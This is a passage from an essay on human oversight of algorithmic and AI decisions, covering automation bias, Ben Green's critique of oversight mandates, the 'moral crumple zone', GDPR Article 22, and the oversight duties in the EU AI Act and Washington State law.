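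A doctor's involvement does not always reassure people. In 2024, Moritz Reis, Florian Reis and Wilfried Kunde published experiments in which 2,280 people read medical advice labeled as coming from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor using AI. People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic when the label mentioned AI, even when it also mentioned a doctor. The two sets of experiments measured different things, and someone may agree to a procedure but still think less of the advice.

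People may prefer a human decision-maker partly for what one usually provides, such as a chance to be heard. Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia found in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022) that people considered human judges fairer than AI judges. The gap narrowed when the AI procedure included a hearing or produced decisions that were easier to understand.

All these participants were reacting to descriptions, so they could not see whether the doctor had studied the case or merely signed the result. Real patients rarely can either. Lee and See note that people trust engineers they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the title. Patients probably trust a result "checked by a doctor" in the same way, but that trust is justified only if the check is as thorough as they imagine.

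### Green's argument against oversight rules

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, thinks that laws on human oversight encourage this kind of misplaced trust. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examines 41 such policies. His argument can be set out as follows:

1. Governments let agencies use algorithms in important decisions on condition that a person oversees them.
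2. This protects the public only if the person can recognise bad outputs and correct them.
3. Research shows that people cannot do this reliably.
4. The condition therefore does not provide the protection it promises.
5. Lawmakers and agencies still treat it as protection, so they accept systems whose flaws would otherwise count against them.
6. Rules on human oversight therefore lend legitimacy to faulty systems and let agencies and suppliers shift responsibility to the overseer.

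Green gives the example of Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sentenced after considering a risk score from a commercial program called COMPAS. Loomis objected that he could not examine how the program worked. In 2016 the state's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider such scores if the scores did not determine the sentence and came with a written warning about their limitations. This safeguard depended on judges giving the right weight to a score whose workings the company kept secret.

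In another case, Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams for theft in January 2020 after facial recognition software matched his driving-licence photograph to a shoplifter. The police chief later said that the software would misidentify people about 96% of the time if officers relied on it alone. The department kept using it and relied on investigators to confirm each match, although investigators had failed to do this properly in Williams's case.

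The third premise is too strong if it means that people can never oversee an algorithm well. Reviewers miss many errors, but how many depends on the task and on how the organisation arranges the work. The argument still holds with the weaker premise that lawmakers usually don't know whether the oversight they require works in the setting they are regulating. The fifth premise has less support, because the two cases show officials using human oversight to defend a contested system but don't show that they would have abandoned the system without that defence.

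Green proposes to put the burden of proof on the agency, in two stages. The agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show evidence that people can oversee it as proposed. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval. At present, critics often have to show that the oversight has failed, after the system has already affected people.

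One reply is that this holds algorithms to a stricter test than the officials they would assist. Nobody requires a welfare office to prove that its caseworkers judge claims accurately. If the office cannot afford a study, it may keep a manual process that makes more mistakes than the algorithm would. This is a good reason to compare a proposed system with present practice instead of with perfection, but it does less to justify dropping the burden of proof, because one faulty rule in software can affect hundreds of thousands of people, as happened with Robodebt.

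It is also hard to say what evidence would be enough. Banks argues that the quality of oversight depends on relationships among people, including those between the professionals who use a system and its developers. An experiment with one reviewer and one screen could miss these relationships. It could also overstate how well oversight works if it gave the reviewer more time than she would have at work. Green told the Financial Times in 2025 that overseers "are on a tight schedule" (quoted in Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025). An agency could address both concerns by running a limited trial in the workplace, at the normal workload, with planted errors to measure how many the staff catch.

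Public review could also become a formality. Few residents have the time or knowledge to assess a technical justification, and an elected council may approve it as routinely as a tired clerk approves a score. Evidence from a workplace trial would at least give residents and councillors a figure to question.

### Who takes the blame

A weak human check can give an AI system legitimacy, and it can also provide someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called the second problem the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the person nearest the failure may absorb the blame, even if she had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and the company behind it.

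One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979. Operators received much of the early blame for misjudging the state of the reactor. They thought a valve had closed because a light on their panel had gone out, but the light showed only that the system had sent a signal to close it. The valve was stuck open, and the designers had not given the operators a direct indication of its position.

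The Tempe crash only partly fits the idea. The operator deserved some blame because she could have watched the road, but she alone faced criminal charges even though accident investigators also blamed Uber.

Ordinary review work can create the same problem without an accident. A reviewer with too little time approves code she has not examined. If that code causes harm, she will be on record as having approved it. Her employer may then discipline her and leave the workload unchanged, so the next reviewer will miss the same kind of error. Blaming the nearest person is therefore unfair and makes the system harder to correct.

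### What an answerable person can offer

Some reasons for involving a person have little to do with accuracy. Suppose software assesses a man's illness as mild and an office refuses him a disability benefit. If an official has to answer for the refusal, he can ask her why she made it. He can tell her that the assessment took place on one of his better days, and she has to consider what he says. If she ignores him, he can complain to her superiors about her conduct. Even if officials reached the right result no more often than the software, he would have received reasons and a hearing, and he would know whom to hold responsible.

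Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally entitles people to human intervention when an organisation makes a decision about them solely by automated means and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. They are also entitled to give their own view and contest the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws heavily on it. A bank therefore cannot necessarily avoid the rule by having an employee sign off on a decision that the score has in effect determined.

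This argument holds only if the official knows the real reasons for the decision and can change it. The judge in Loomis's case could explain the sentence but not how COMPAS had calculated its score. An official in that position may give plausible reasons that had no influence on the result. If she cannot change the decision, a hearing only wastes the applicant's time.

The argument also does not always require a person in the loop. An office could automate its first decisions and give anyone who objects a prompt hearing with an official who has full authority to decide again. An organisation can also be responsible when no employee took part. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about refunds, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

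When a decision takes effect at once and does serious harm, as when police arrest someone or a court sends him to prison, a person should be answerable for it beforehand, because a hearing afterwards is a poor substitute. The organisation has to give that person enough time, information and authority to overrule the software, and it must also answer for the workload and the choice of software. Otherwise the person becomes a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for failures she had little power to prevent.

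### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Developers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias.

Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement, since people in several experiments knew the machine could be wrong and still followed its bad advice. Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) that the law concentrates on developers and does not do enough about design and working conditions that cause the bias. Article 26 does require organisations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority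 and support.

Article 14 also requires two people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Lawmakers can waive this requirement for police and border authorities where they consider it disproportionate.

These duties do not apply yet. Under a 2026 amendment, they take effect on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

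Washington State's law on facial recognition, in effect since 2021, is narrower. It requires state and local agencies to ensure "meaningful human review" of decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as those about housing, employment or criminal justice. Reviewers must be trained and have the authority to change the decision. Agencies must also publish a report on how they will use the software, invite public comment and hold community meetings. This process resembles the second stage of Green's proposal but does not give the public a vote.

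Neither law requires an agency or company to show what share of errors its overseers catch. Green surveyed policies including the draft AI Act and found none that required anyone to test human oversight before relying on it. The final Act comes closer by requiring developers to test their systems and include an assessment of the necessary oversight measures in their technical documentation. But that assessment could describe the controls and training without measuring whether people use them well. Washington's law requires an agency to test facial recognition software under operating conditions before using it for such decisions, but does not require it to test the people who review the software's matches.
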